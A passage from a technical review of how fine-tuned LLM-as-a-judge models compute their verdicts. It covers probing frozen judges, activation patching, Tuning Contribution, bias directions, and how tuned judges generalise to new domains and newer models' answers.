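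Mukherjee and Sitaram attribute the correlation to surface cues distorting the final verdict more than the information inside the judge. Part of the correlation could have a simpler cause. A probe trained on labels that length predicts can learn to use length, and on RewardBench 2 the length-only classifier beat both probes. The results with surface features removed suggest that this isn't the whole explanation on LLMBar. Even so, a large gain from probing doesn't by itself mean that the judge had hidden knowledge of quality.

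Probes that learn cues specific to one benchmark should also transfer poorly to others, and these did. Moving a probe from LLMBar to RewardBench 2 without retraining lowered its score by 29 points.

The team also expected no gain when a judge scores one answer at a time, because there is no second answer whose position or length could bias the comparison. They found no gain on two benchmarks of answers in Indian languages. This only weakly supports their explanation, because the judges' own scores barely correlated with the human scores there (−0.006 and 0.013). Another possible explanation is that the probes had too few labels, with 80 graded scores per benchmark, or that the judges had too little relevant information.

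### Editing the activations

Mukherjee and Sitaram tested causal influence in 41 of the judges. In one experiment, they ran a judge on a pair of answers and again with the answers swapped, then copied the activations at one depth from the swapped run into the original run and let the judge finish. For the median judge, the earliest depth at which this changed most verdicts was 58% of the way through the layers. The logit lens did not reveal the final verdict until 91%. In 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements, edits could change the verdict at an earlier depth than the lens could reveal it. The depths are approximate because the team tested only ten depths, with 8 to 12 pairs per judge.

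Other edits targeted known shortcuts. Disabling a few influential attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, reduced position bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Disabling heads chosen on one benchmark reduced the bias by 51% on others. The team also found directions in the activations that represent length. Removing them changed the team's measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, but agreement with human labels stayed the same, so these judges didn't get any better at assessing quality.

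The team edited the judges as released, without training them on the benchmarks' labels. Anyone who fine-tunes one of these models therefore starts with its position and length biases. The experiment doesn't show whether these biases came from pretraining or later training, which for several of the judges included fine-tuning for judging.

Direct logit attribution, a less compute-intensive method of finding influential components, gave misleading results. It estimates a component's importance from its direct contribution to the output, but about 82% of the biased effect passed through later parts of the model. As a result, its rankings had a correlation of only 0.31 with the effects of disabling the components.

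### Whether the judge uses what the probe finds

One way to test whether a judge uses the direction a probe finds is to remove that direction from the activations and see whether the verdicts get worse. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed it at every layer in five judges on MT-Bench. No judge's F1 score changed by more than 0.03, which they took as evidence that the judges don't use the features the probes find.

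However, removing one direction may leave the information in place. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, illustrates this with a model that stores the same yes-or-no fact $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$. If the first probe reads the first number, setting that number to zero leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can read the fact from the second number. If the model uses the second number, its performance won't change, even though it depends on the fact.

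Jiang found such copies in small models trained on tasks such as tracking nested brackets. When Jiang deleted a probe's direction, a newly trained probe recovered the original accuracy in every case tested. Jiang then removed one direction after another until linear probes could no longer recover the information. In two pretrained models, this lowered accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while removing as many random directions lowered it by less than 3%.

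The experiment shows that Maiya and colleagues' small change in F1 can't rule out that their judges used the information. It doesn't show that the judges did use it, because the models it tested weren't judges. To repeat the test properly, Maiya and colleagues would have to train a new probe after each removal and confirm that it fails. Even then, information in a form that linear probes miss could remain.

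### Probing and fine-tuning with the same labels

Mukherjee and Sitaram also compared full fine-tuning of Mistral-Small-24B with a lens probe on a frozen copy of the model. They trained both on the same 3,349 human-labelled pairs from four benchmarks. The probe had 41 trainable parameters, and the fine-tuned model had 23.6 billion. Results are given as the percentage correct.

| Test pairs | Untouched judge | Full fine-tuning | Probe on the frozen judge |
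|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 (225) | 78.7 | 81.8 | 89.3 |
| JudgeBench (93) | 54.8 | 49.5 | 57.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (225) | 71.6 | 56.9 | 70.7 |
| All, with 47 from LLMBar (590) | 70.0 | 65.9 | 75.3 |

Fine-tuning mainly taught the judge to answer in the required format. The share of answers that a program could read rose from 0.3% to 100%. The better formatting had little effect on accuracy, presumably because the team took verdicts from the probabilities of the verdict words, not the written answer. Accuracy fell by almost 15 points on the safety pairs and rose by only 2.5 points on the rest.

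The probe gained 5 points from the same pairs, so the labels evidently contained useful information that this fine-tuning run did not use. But Mukherjee and Sitaram warn that they used a standard recipe without tuning its settings. A better recipe might avoid the drop in safety accuracy, and they don't claim that probes beat well-tuned fine-tuning in general. The run also covers only one judge.

In a separate comparison with 256 labels, LoRA scored an average of 72.4% across four judges and three benchmarks, compared with 63.4% for the probe and 55.0% for the raw verdicts. On the safety pairs, the probe lowered accuracy from 66.7% to 59.2%, while LoRA raised it to 75.3%. Freezing a judge's weights is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to preserve its accuracy on safety pairs.

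Part of LoRA's 9-point lead could come from making better use of features the base model already had, rather than from adding new ones. The lens probe uses only one number per layer and ignores most of what the activations contain.

Other comparisons give mixed results too. With 5,000 labels, Maiya and colleagues' probes outperformed both LoRA and full fine-tuning on Gemma 2 models of three sizes. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained a probe and a LoRA classifier on 500 labelled pairs using the small model Qwen 3 0.6B. The probe was more accurate on two preference datasets (57.7% against 56.5%, and 62.1% against 57.2%), but LoRA was much more accurate on the third, Nectar (85.5% against 75.3%).

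### Does accuracy measure the model or the probe?

A probe may score well because it memorised useful associations during its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with probes that predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In their control task, each word gets a random tag, which stays the same in the training and test data. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

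| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the neural network was far better at memorising random ones. Its accuracy on the real tags is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

Mukherjee and Sitaram's shuffled labels are a different control, because memorising a random label for one pair doesn't help with a new pair. Probes trained on them scored near chance, which is evidence against a leak between the training and test data. The probes trained on true labels could still have recognised something recurring, such as the style of a particular chatbot whose answers usually won.

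The hospital could adapt the control task by giving each version of its chatbot a fixed random label. If a probe predicts these labels well on new answers, it can distinguish the versions and might be using them as a shortcut for quality. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses both kinds of control in a case where a probe could predict success from an activation's position alone. One control gives each position a fixed random label, and the other shuffles the real labels within each position. The hospital could likewise shuffle the physicians' scores within each chatbot version to test whether a probe does more than distinguish the versions.

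*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the random tags in control tasks don't resemble natural language, where a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control-task accuracy drops substantially when the probed model has random weights. The control score therefore depends on the model's activations as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise.

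Random weights are also a more direct control for the effect of pretraining. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) compares a frozen pretrained model with one of the same design whose main layers have random weights, training the same parts of both. The gap between their scores estimates what the pretrained layers contribute. Such a baseline can be strong. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 96.3% on parts of speech with an untrained layer on top of ELMo's word vectors, less than a point below its score with the trained layer. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), probes could partly predict the coordinates of places from a model with randomised layers, because it kept its pretrained word embeddings.

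A probe would still get some information about length and vocabulary from a judge with random weights. If a probe on the hospital's frozen judge scored 80% and one on a randomised copy scored 75%, most of the first probe's score could be achieved without pretraining.

### Predicting when a verdict will flip

A probe's labels can come from the judge's own behaviour instead of from people. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) had four judges assess 534 JudgeBench pairs in both orders and recorded whether each judge's preferred answer changed. It changed in 31% to 50% of pairs, depending on the judge. A probe then predicted these changes from activations recorded just before the verdict in the first order.

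The probes' scores are AUROCs, the probability that a randomly chosen pair that flips gets a higher risk score than one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. The probes scored from 0.621 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.850 for Qwen3-8B, which was 0.062 to 0.113 higher than a baseline that combined the judge's stated confidence, the probabilities of its verdicts, its first choice and the answers' lengths. Without retraining, the probes scored 0.685 to 0.853 on pairs from MT-Bench.

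Because the training used no human verdicts, the probes can't have given the judges a preference or picked one up from annotators. Sensitivity to order was already part of each judge's prior, and the judge's activations contained signs of when order would flip its verdict. Shaik and colleagues don't claim that these signs cause the flips. The signs could reflect something that accompanies flips, such as how close the two answers are in quality.

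The hospital could use such a probe to select the pairs that most need judging in both orders. In the experiment, the first verdict was right on 60% to 69% of the pairs whose verdict didn't flip and 47% to 51% of those whose verdict did.

### Attributing information to the prior

Galatolo and Beloucif trained the same kind of probe on models that had only been pretrained and on versions with later preference training, using three model families and three preference datasets. In all nine combinations, the probes' scores on the two versions differed by at most 2.1 points, which is within the uncertainty of the estimates. Most of the information that these probes used was therefore available after pretraining alone. However, the models' verdicts didn't always reflect this information. When prompted as a judge, the instruction-tuned Qwen 3 0.6B was at chance on all three datasets, while the probes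 on its pretrained version scored 58% to 75%.

Some of that information may be about surface features, since the highest scores came from Nectar, where the probe's errors were related to differences in length. Galatolo and Beloucif also report that later training erases some less mainstream preferences. Their evidence is that the average activations for preferred and rejected answers moved closer together on PRISM, a dataset of preferences from culturally diverse people. The averages can move closer without the information disappearing, so a drop in probe accuracy would be stronger evidence.

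Maiya and colleagues' unsupervised probes separate the two sources further, because they use no human labels to find their direction. For each pair, the team completed the prompt once with "Choice 1" and once with "Choice 2" and recorded how the activations differed. The probe's direction is the one along which these differences vary most across pairs. Someone still has to decide which end of that direction means "better". On MT-Bench, these probes agreed with people about as well as probes trained on labels (F1 scores were roughly 0.8 for both), so the labels added little there to what already stood out in the activations.

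Labels helped more on ratings of text quality, but they also made the probes more specific to their training data. With Llama 3.1 70B, a probe trained on labelled news summaries scored 0.66 on a second set of summaries, while an unsupervised probe trained on the same data scored 0.76. Since the model was frozen, the difference must come from how the labels changed the probe's direction. All these models were instruction-tuned, so the shared direction doesn't necessarily come from pretraining.

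Suppose the hospital's untouched judge gets 70% of held-out verdicts right, a probe trained on the physicians' 300 scores gets 82%, and a judge fine-tuned on the same scores gets 83%. The base model's features could then explain nearly all of the gain, though fine-tuning might have reached it by another route. If the fine-tuned judge got 90%, the 8 points above the probe would be harder to attribute. Fine-tuning could have created new features or used information that a linear probe can't read. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) explains that a linear probe can fail even when the information is present. An engineer could narrow down the explanation by training a small neural network on the same frozen activations, with a control task to check how much it memorises.

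## Comparing the tuned judge with its base model from the inside

If a fine-tuned judge beats a probe on its frozen base model, the two accuracies don't show what fine-tuning changed. An engineer who has both models can run them on the same case and compare their internal computations. In a typical language model, each token has a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to it. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's numbers separately. The model computes its verdict from the residual stream at the last token.

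### Summaries with planted errors

*Beyond Scores* (Vasava and Jiang, 2026) traced how two fine-tuned judges, Themis (based on Llama-3-8B) and Prometheus (based on Mistral-7B), rate summaries from 1 to 5. GPT-4o inserted one error into each clean news summary, so the two versions differed in only a few known tokens. Four types of error affected readability: a wrong preposition, a wrong tense, a misspelling, or words and clauses in the wrong order. The other four affected content: a swapped name, a changed number or date, a pronoun that refers to the wrong person or thing, or an antonym or negation that reverses the meaning.

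The team drew 200 pairs per type with each of three random seeds and kept those in which the error changed the judge's rating. In one analysis, roughly 25% to 40% of the readability pairs and 50% to 70% of the content pairs passed this filter. The results therefore describe how the judges process errors that change their ratings, but can't explain why the judges miss other errors.

### Activation patching, the logit lens and head knockout

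Activation patching tests whether the activations at one place in the model affect the verdict. The experimenter runs the judge on the clean summary and saves its activations. The judge then reads the corrupted summary, but at one layer and token the experimenter replaces its activations with the saved ones and lets it finish. If $X$ is a measure of the output, such as the expected rating, the normalised effect is

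$$\text{effect} = \frac{X_{\text{patched}} - X_{\text{corrupt}}}{X_{\text{clean}} - X_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

Suppose a judge's expected rating is 4 for the clean summary and 2 for the corrupted one. If patching one layer raises the second rating to 3, the effect is 0.5. An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the rating, and 1 means it fully restored the clean rating.

Patching at the altered word had the most effect in the MLPs of layers 0 to 5. At the last token of the prompt, patching attention had the most effect in layers 13 to 15 of Themis, and patching MLPs had the most effect in later layers, up to the last, layer 31. Around the middle of the model, attention seems to carry information about the error to the last token, and later MLPs seem to turn it into a rating.

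The logit lens, which reads each layer through the model's final output step, shows when the rating becomes readable. In Themis, all five ratings had almost no probability until about layer 22, and the steepest rise came at layer 26, compared with layer 25 in Prometheus. The lens can miss a rating that an earlier layer stores differently from the last layer, and it lagged in most of Mukherjee and Sitaram's judges. Layer 26 is therefore a late estimate of when Themis computes its rating.

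Head knockout sets the output of one attention head to zero while the judge reads the corrupted summary, and measures the effect with the same formula. A positive effect means that removing the head moved the rating back towards the clean one, so the head had contributed to the drop. A negative effect means the head had limited the drop. Vasava and Jiang did this for all 1,024 heads in each judge. In Themis, 30% of the influential heads were in layers 10 and 11, almost five times what an even spread would give. In Prometheus, 40% were in layers 10 to 15, about twice an even spread.

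### What Llama-3-8B already does

The comparison with Llama-3-8B before any judge training is the most informative for tracing a verdict to its source. Vasava and Jiang repeated the patching and logit-lens analyses on this model with the same kinds of error and the same prompt.

| | Llama-3-8B | Themis |
|---|---|---|
| Attention carries error information to the last token | Around layer 13 | Layers 13 to 15 |
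| Rating becomes readable | Layer 28 | Layer 26 |
| Average MLP effect at the last token, below layer 15 | 0.056 | 0.010 |
| Average MLP effect at the last token, layer 15 and above | 0.131 | 0.151 |

The base model already routed the information in much the same way as the tuned judge. Fine-tuning made the rating readable two layers earlier and reduced the early MLPs' effect at the last token by more than 80%. Vasava and Jiang conclude that it reshaped an existing process rather than building one from scratch. They also report that the late MLPs' effect stayed the same, but their figure for Themis in that comparison, 0.125, matches their result for swapped names alone. The average over all eight error types is 0.151, so the late MLPs may have gained some influence.

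The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence comes from one judge, Themis. There is no matching test of Mistral-7B, the base model of Prometheus. The last MLP in Prometheus pushes the rating in the opposite direction from the last MLP in Themis, and without that test we can't tell whether this came from Mistral or from judge training. Each judge's layer estimates were the same on a second set of summaries, from the BBC, which suggests that the pattern in the tuned judges is stable, but the comparison with the base model covers only the first set.

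Even for Themis, the comparison leaves out much of what the model could have learned from its task labels. The team did not run head knockout on Llama-3-8B, so the influence of the heads in layers 10 and 11 could come from pretraining or fine-tuning. They also did not compare the two models' ratings. Themis typically gave a 2 to summaries with a swapped name and a 4 to those with a wrong tense, and it might have learned this ordering by severity from the labels. The team analysed the two models on different pairs, because each analysis kept only the pairs that changed that model's rating.

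The move from layer 28 to layer 26 may have little to do with quality. All five ratings start with almost no probability, so the lens partly measures how early the model starts to predict any rating, and any training on ratings could make that happen earlier. The shuffled-label control, a copy of Llama-3-8B trained on shuffled ratings, would help test this. If that copy also reached layer 26, the shift would come from learning the format. If it stayed at layer 28, the shift would depend on the labels being matched to the right summaries.

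Some behavioural evidence also supports reshaping. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) reports that base models can already approximate an external judge's scores for their own answers, and that training on about 160 examples noticeably improves this ability. Training on so few examples is more likely to bring out an existing ability than to create one.

### Judge circuits in models without judge training

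If judging relies on circuits that exist before judge training, ordinary instruction-tuned models should have them too. A circuit is a set of components and connections through which a model computes a result. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked for such circuits in five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They estimated each connection's importance with a faster approximation of activation patching, once when the model rated a text from 1 to 5 and once when it classified the same text, for example with yes or no.

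The two circuits overlapped in the middle and late layers. Feldhus and colleagues call the shared part the latent evaluator and the parts specific to one format the task formatters. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference between a good and a bad case. This split could explain why a model's answers contradict each other when the format changes. Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of the same boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

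Feldhus and colleagues tested the split by copying the evaluator's activations from a prompt with a top rating into a yes-or-no prompt that the model would otherwise have answered "no". In Qwen2.5-7B, this flipped at least 99% of answers on three of the five tasks. On RewardBench's preference pairs, it flipped all of the answers in Qwen2.5-7B but only 5% to 41% in the other four models, some of which had very few usable pairs. The researchers attribute the failures to the formatters, since changing the activations along a single direction still moved the output. But the evaluator itself may depend on the format in these models.

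The evaluator's components sometimes also carry knowledge that a judge needs. Switching them off in Gemma-3-12B cut accuracy on clinical questions from 79% to 18%, while switching off the same number of random components cut it to 56%. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching off the evaluator did less damage than switching off random components, but clinical accuracy still fell from 78% to 48%. Fine-tuning that changes the evaluator's components could therefore affect a medical judge's knowledge as well as its standards.

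None of the five models had been fine-tuned as a judge for these tasks. If tuned judges also have a separate evaluator and formatters, training on labels that only correct how the judge uses the scale might mainly change the formatters, while training on labels that reflect a new criterion might change the evaluator. Tracing both circuits before and after fine-tuning would test this.

### Tuning Contribution

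Patching shows where a model processes information, but it doesn't divide one particular verdict between the base model and fine-tuning. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, propose a measure for single prompts called Tuning Contribution. It requires the weights of both models and costs about as much as running the model twice:

1. Convert the prompt into the tuned model's starting state, $x_0$.
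2. At layer $l$, run the base model's layer on the tuned model's current state $x_l$. The output is the base part, $P_l$.
3. Run the tuned model's layer on the same state and subtract $P_l$. The difference is the fine-tuning part, $F_l$.
4. Add both parts to get the next state, $x_{l+1} = x_l + P_l + F_l$, and continue to the last layer.
5. Add up the base parts and the fine-tuning parts at the last token, and compare the sizes of the two sums:

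$$\text{TuCo} = \frac{\lVert \sum_l F_l \rVert}{\lVert \sum_l P_l \rVert + \lVert \sum_l F_l \rVert}$$

Step 2 uses the tuned model's state because the two models' states differ after the first change. If each model ran separately, the difference at layer 20 would combine the effect of fine-tuning on that layer with its effects on earlier layers. The split is exact because the final state is $x_0$ plus the two sums. Nuti and colleagues call $P_l$ the pre-training component, but for a judge built on an instruction-tuned model it also includes the effects of instruction tuning.

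One test of Tuning Contribution compared 1,000 extracts of web text, which resembles pretraining data, with chats between people and an AI assistant, where the measure should be higher. The measure separated the two kinds of text with an AUROC of 0.89 to 1.00 in eight of nine models and 0.63 in the ninth, Zephyr Gemma. This is good evidence that it responds to the kind of text that fine-tuning targets, but it doesn't show that a value of 0.20 means fine-tuning caused a fifth of the output.

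They also proved that if the fine-tuning part stays small relative to the base part at every layer, the two models' final states must be close. But the bound on the difference between those states can grow exponentially with depth. If each base layer's output can change by as much as its input does, the bound includes a factor of 2 per layer, which multiplies to about 4 billion over 32 layers. A small Tuning Contribution therefore guarantees very little about how close a real judge's final state is to its base model's.

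### A small part can decide the verdict

In an invented example with only two numbers in the residual stream, the base parts add up to $(3, 4)$ and the fine-tuning parts to $(0, 1.25)$. Their ordinary lengths are 5 and 1.25, so Tuning Contribution is $1.25 / 6.25 = 0.20$. (Nuti and colleagues' definition adds up absolute values instead, which gives 0.15.)

The verdict depends on only one direction in this space. Suppose the judge's score is the dot product of the final state with the verdict direction $(0.8, -0.6)$, the starting state adds nothing, and a negative score means rejection:

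$$(3, 4) \cdot (0.8, -0.6) = 2.4 - 2.4 = 0$$
$$(0, 1.25) \cdot (0.8, -0.6) = -0.75$$

The base part is four times as long as the fine-tuning part but contributes nothing to the score, so the rejection comes entirely from fine-tuning. The opposite can also happen. If the fine-tuning parts added up to $(6, 8)$ and the base parts to $(0.8, -0.6)$, Tuning Contribution would be 0.91, but the score of 1 would come entirely from the base part.

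The size of a change inside a model is thus a poor guide to how much it affects the verdict. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which describes a method for finding features that differ between a base model and its tuned version, reports that small shifts in activations can have very large effects on behaviour.

In the extreme case of a probe on a frozen judge, the Tuning Contribution is exactly zero, yet Mukherjee and Sitaram's probe raised accuracy on LLMBar from 43.7% to 77.4% with 256 labels.

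### Projecting onto the verdict direction

A better measure for judges would count only what each part adds along the verdict direction. In a reward model, this direction is the scalar head's weight vector $w$. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, uses it to divide a reward among a model's layers. Applying the same idea to the two parts of Tuning Contribution gives

$$r = b + w \cdot x_0 + \sum_l w \cdot P_l + \sum_l w \cdot F_l$$

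where $b$ is the head's constant and all terms are taken at the last token, after accounting for the model's final normalisation. For two answers to one question, the engineer can subtract one breakdown from the other. The constant cancels, and so does the starting state if both answers end with the same token. In a generative judge, the difference between the output vectors of the words "acceptable" and "unacceptable" can serve as the direction.

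The two contributions should stay as signed numbers, because percentages would hide cases where they nearly cancel. For example, if the base part adds 5 points to an answer's score and the fine-tuning part removes 5.5, the net effect is −0.5.

There seem to be no published measurements of Tuning Contribution on a fine-tuned judge, in either the original or the projected form. In the projected form, even the base part's contribution would depend on the task labels, because a new scalar head learns $w$ from them. The measure can also count an effect of fine-tuning as the base part's when that effect passes through a layer that fine-tuning left unchanged. Suppose a two-layer model starts at 0, and fine-tuning makes the first layer add 1 where the base layer would add nothing. The second layer is the same in both models and adds nine times whatever it receives. The tuned model ends at 10, and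 the measure assigns 9 of this to the base part, even though the base model alone would end at 0.

Nadaf's results suggest that this problem is serious. In two public reward models, the components that contributed most along $w$ were usually not the ones that had the largest effect when patched. The average rank correlation between contribution and patching effect was −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other. In one example, the last three MLPs contributed the most, but patching the first two had the largest effect. The test used only three pairs per model, so the exact correlations are uncertain. Still, only an intervention can show what the score depended on, because a projected contribution measures just what each component adds directly to the score.

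### Scaling the fine-tuning part up or down

One such intervention multiplies the fine-tuning part by a number $\alpha$ at every layer:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + P_l + \alpha F_l$$

This is the tuned model when $\alpha = 1$ and the base model when $\alpha = 0$. Nuti and colleagues varied $\alpha$ between 0.75 and 1.25 on 23 sets of yes-or-no questions about personality and political views. When they chose the value that most reduced agreement with the statements, agreement on held-out questions fell by an average of 2.8% to 25.2%, depending on the model. The fine-tuning part therefore affects behaviour, but its size doesn't measure how much.

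For a judge trained with LoRA, an engineer can scale the weight correction instead. *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026) does this for a model that answers questions about well-drilling reports, using $W_0 + \lambda\, \Delta W$ with $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1. The engineer has to scale the product $BA$ once, because multiplying both $A$ and $B$ by 0.5 would leave a quarter of the correction instead of half. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes the same pitfall when combining two judges, one trained to score single answers and one trained to compare pairs. That is the closest use of the technique on judges, but it blends two tuned judges rather than a judge and its base model.

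In *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*, Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026) blended tuned models with their base models. Some of their customer-support models assign a label to a call, which resembles judging. On four internal tasks, fine-tuning had raised Qwen3.5-9B's average score by about 19 points. Halving the weight change preserved this gain and raised the average by another 1.7 points. The same halving reduced the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B's gain of more than 30 points by 9.6 points. If the effect of the weight change were proportional to its size, both models would have lost half of their gains.

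The hospital could run its tuned judge at several values of $\alpha$ or $\lambda$ and record where each verdict changes. A verdict that flips only near 0 needs little of the fine-tuning, while one that flips at 0.9 depends on nearly all of it. A verdict that never flips may still be supported by both pretraining and the task labels. For a reward model, setting $\alpha$ to 0 applies the trained head to the base model's activations, so the result also depends on how well the head works with those activations.

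### The geometry of judge bias

The direction of a change also matters in deciding whether a judge has inherited a particular bias. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) edited answers to include cues that should not affect their scores, such as a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. Such negative notes lowered the scores Llama-3.1-8B gave by an average of 1.56 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The team then compared the judge's activations with and without each of seven kinds of cue.

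Each bias corresponded to about three to five directions in the activations at layer 25. The biased activations were no larger than the ordinary ones at any layer before the final output step, so measuring size would have missed the difference. Adding a bias direction to the activations for a clean answer reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it from the activations for a biased answer largely restored the original score. Random directions of the same size had at most a tenth of the effect. On three benchmarks not used to find the directions, a simple classifier used the directions to predict which answers would lose at least a point. Its AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.63 for a language model that read only the text.

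These judges were prompted and had no task labels, so their biases came from their priors. An engineer could find the same directions in the hospital's base model and subtract them from the tuned judge's activations. If this removed the tuned judge's bias, the judge would probably still be using an inherited direction. If it had little effect, fine-tuning might have taught the judge the bias in another form or moved the inherited direction. The test would need both random directions and directions for other biases as controls, because in the original experiment a direction for a different bias still had 40% to 50% of the effect of the matching one.

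## Fine-tuned judges in domains they were not trained on

An engineer can also compare a tuned judge's verdicts with its base model's on cases from a new domain. If the hospital tunes a judge on cardiology answers and then uses it in dermatology, the linear theory predicts two kinds of failure. The judge may give the same verdicts as the base model, or it may apply a shortcut it learned from its labels, such as accepting terse answers. The remedy depends on which failure occurs. More varied cardiology labels might break the shortcut, but they would do little for a judge whose labels barely affect its verdicts on dermatology cases.

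### Counting the errors that only the tuned judge makes

Comparing individual errors can distinguish the two failures, but accuracy in the new domain can't. In a hypothetical test, physicians mark 200 dermatology answers as acceptable or unacceptable. The untuned base model gets 140 right, and so does each of two judges fine-tuned from it on different sets of cardiology labels.

| Dermatology answers | Judge A | Judge B |
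|---|---|---|
| Tuned judge and base model both right | 134 | 100 |
| Only the tuned judge right | 6 | 40 |
| Only the tuned judge wrong | 6 | 40 |
| Both wrong | 54 | 20 |

Judge A repeats 54 of the base model's 60 errors, so it has largely returned to the base model's verdicts. Judge B repeats 20 of them, close to the 18 expected by chance if two judges each make 60 errors in 200 verdicts (60 × 60 / 200). In Judge B, fine-tuning corrected 40 of the base model's errors and added 40 new ones.

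Some of judge B's new errors may be due to chance in training, so the engineer should tune it again with other random seeds and keep only the errors that recur. Judge B might also make as many errors of its own on new cardiology answers as on dermatology answers, in which case the change of field isn't the cause. Even errors that appear only in dermatology could come from lost knowledge rather than a shortcut. If 30 of the 40 errors are cases where judge B accepted a terse, wrong answer, the engineer can have those answers lengthened without changing their content and see whether the judge then rejects them. The failure-attribution experiment moved a cue in a similar way.

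Shared errors are ambiguous too, because the labels may have independently supported the base model's wrong verdict, or the physicians may have mislabelled the case. On a five-point scale, an error should count as shared only if both models are wrong in the same direction. Unreadable verdicts should be counted separately because they are not evidence of the base model's preferences. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, untuned Vicuna-13B failed to produce a pair of scores for 77% of questions.

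Published studies often report only the two accuracies, but these can still be informative. If $T$ is the share of cases that only the tuned judge gets wrong and $C$ the share that only it gets right, then

$$T - C = \text{accuracy of base model} - \text{accuracy of tuned judge}$$

Since $C$ can't be negative, a tuned judge that scores 10 points below its base model must make new errors on at least 10% of cases. If the tuned judge scores higher, the formula gives no useful minimum.

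### Answers from newer models

A judge may face new subject matter, new questions on a familiar subject, answers from new models, a new language or a new scoring format. Moving from cardiology to dermatology changes at least the subject matter and the questions. None of the experiments below isolates the effect of a new language.

Singh and colleagues varied the questions and the answer-writing models separately. They had two groups of open models answer Olympiad-style mathematics problems from the DeepScaleR dataset. The weaker, mostly older models solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the stronger, mostly newer ones solved 42% to 50%. Each pair of answers the judge compared contained one right and one wrong answer from the same model, so recognising a better model's style wouldn't help. A verdict counted as correct only if the judge chose the right answer in both orders, which random guessing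 would achieve in 25% of pairs.

The team trained judges from three base models on about 70,000 examples from one group or the other, using reasoning written by GPT-4o. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the judge to reproduce reasoning that reached the right verdict. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained it to prefer this reasoning over reasoning that reached the wrong verdict. A third method combined the two.

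The results below are changes in percentage points. The first column compares newer with older answers for judges trained on older ones. The next two show the effect of training on newer answers instead. The last two compare unseen questions with training questions that had new answers, using the same group of models for training and testing.

| Judge | Newer vs older answers | Effect of newer training data on newer answers | Effect of newer training data on older answers | Unseen questions, older answers | Unseen questions, newer answers |
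|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untuned | −3.0 | | | −1.7 | −0.7 |
| SFT | −4.1 | +0.3 | −1.9 | −2.1 | −4.2 |
| DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 | −4.5 | −2.8 |
| SFT and DPO | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 | −4.9 | −5.9 |
| Ministral-8B, untuned | −4.7 | | | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| SFT | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 | −2.1 | +0.6 |
| DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 | −4.6 | −5.5 |
| SFT and DPO | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 | −4.7 | −6.4 |
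| Mistral-24B, untuned | −2.7 | | | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| SFT | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 | −4.7 | −2.4 |
| DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 | −8.0 | −9.4 |
| SFT and DPO | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 | −5.5 | −10.2 |

Training judges on older answers improved their accuracy on newer ones by about as many points, on average, as on older ones. All nine trained judges did worse on the newer answers, and Singh and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned judges struggle with newer models' answers. But the untuned models lost almost as much accuracy, an average of 3.5 points compared with 3.6 for the tuned judges. Newer answers were harder for both, perhaps because a stronger model's mistakes are more convincing. The comparison is imperfect because the untuned models scored only 28% to 41%, so they had less accuracy to lose.

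Training judges on newer answers improved their accuracy on them in every case, by up to 7.6 points, with the largest gains when the method included DPO. Compared with the untuned models, these judges improved by about 5 points more on newer answers than on older ones, so some of what they learned was specific to the answers they had trained on. Their accuracy on older answers was still within about 3 points of that of judges trained on older answers, so a developer who updates a judge this way loses little accuracy on them.

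### Questions the judge has not seen

The loss on unseen questions comes mostly from fine-tuning. In 17 of 18 comparisons, the tuned judge did worse on unseen questions than on new answers to its training questions, by up to 10.2 points. The untuned models lost at most 1.7 points. This is probably because the tuned judges had learned the right final answers to many training questions, which would help them assess new answers to those questions but not to others.

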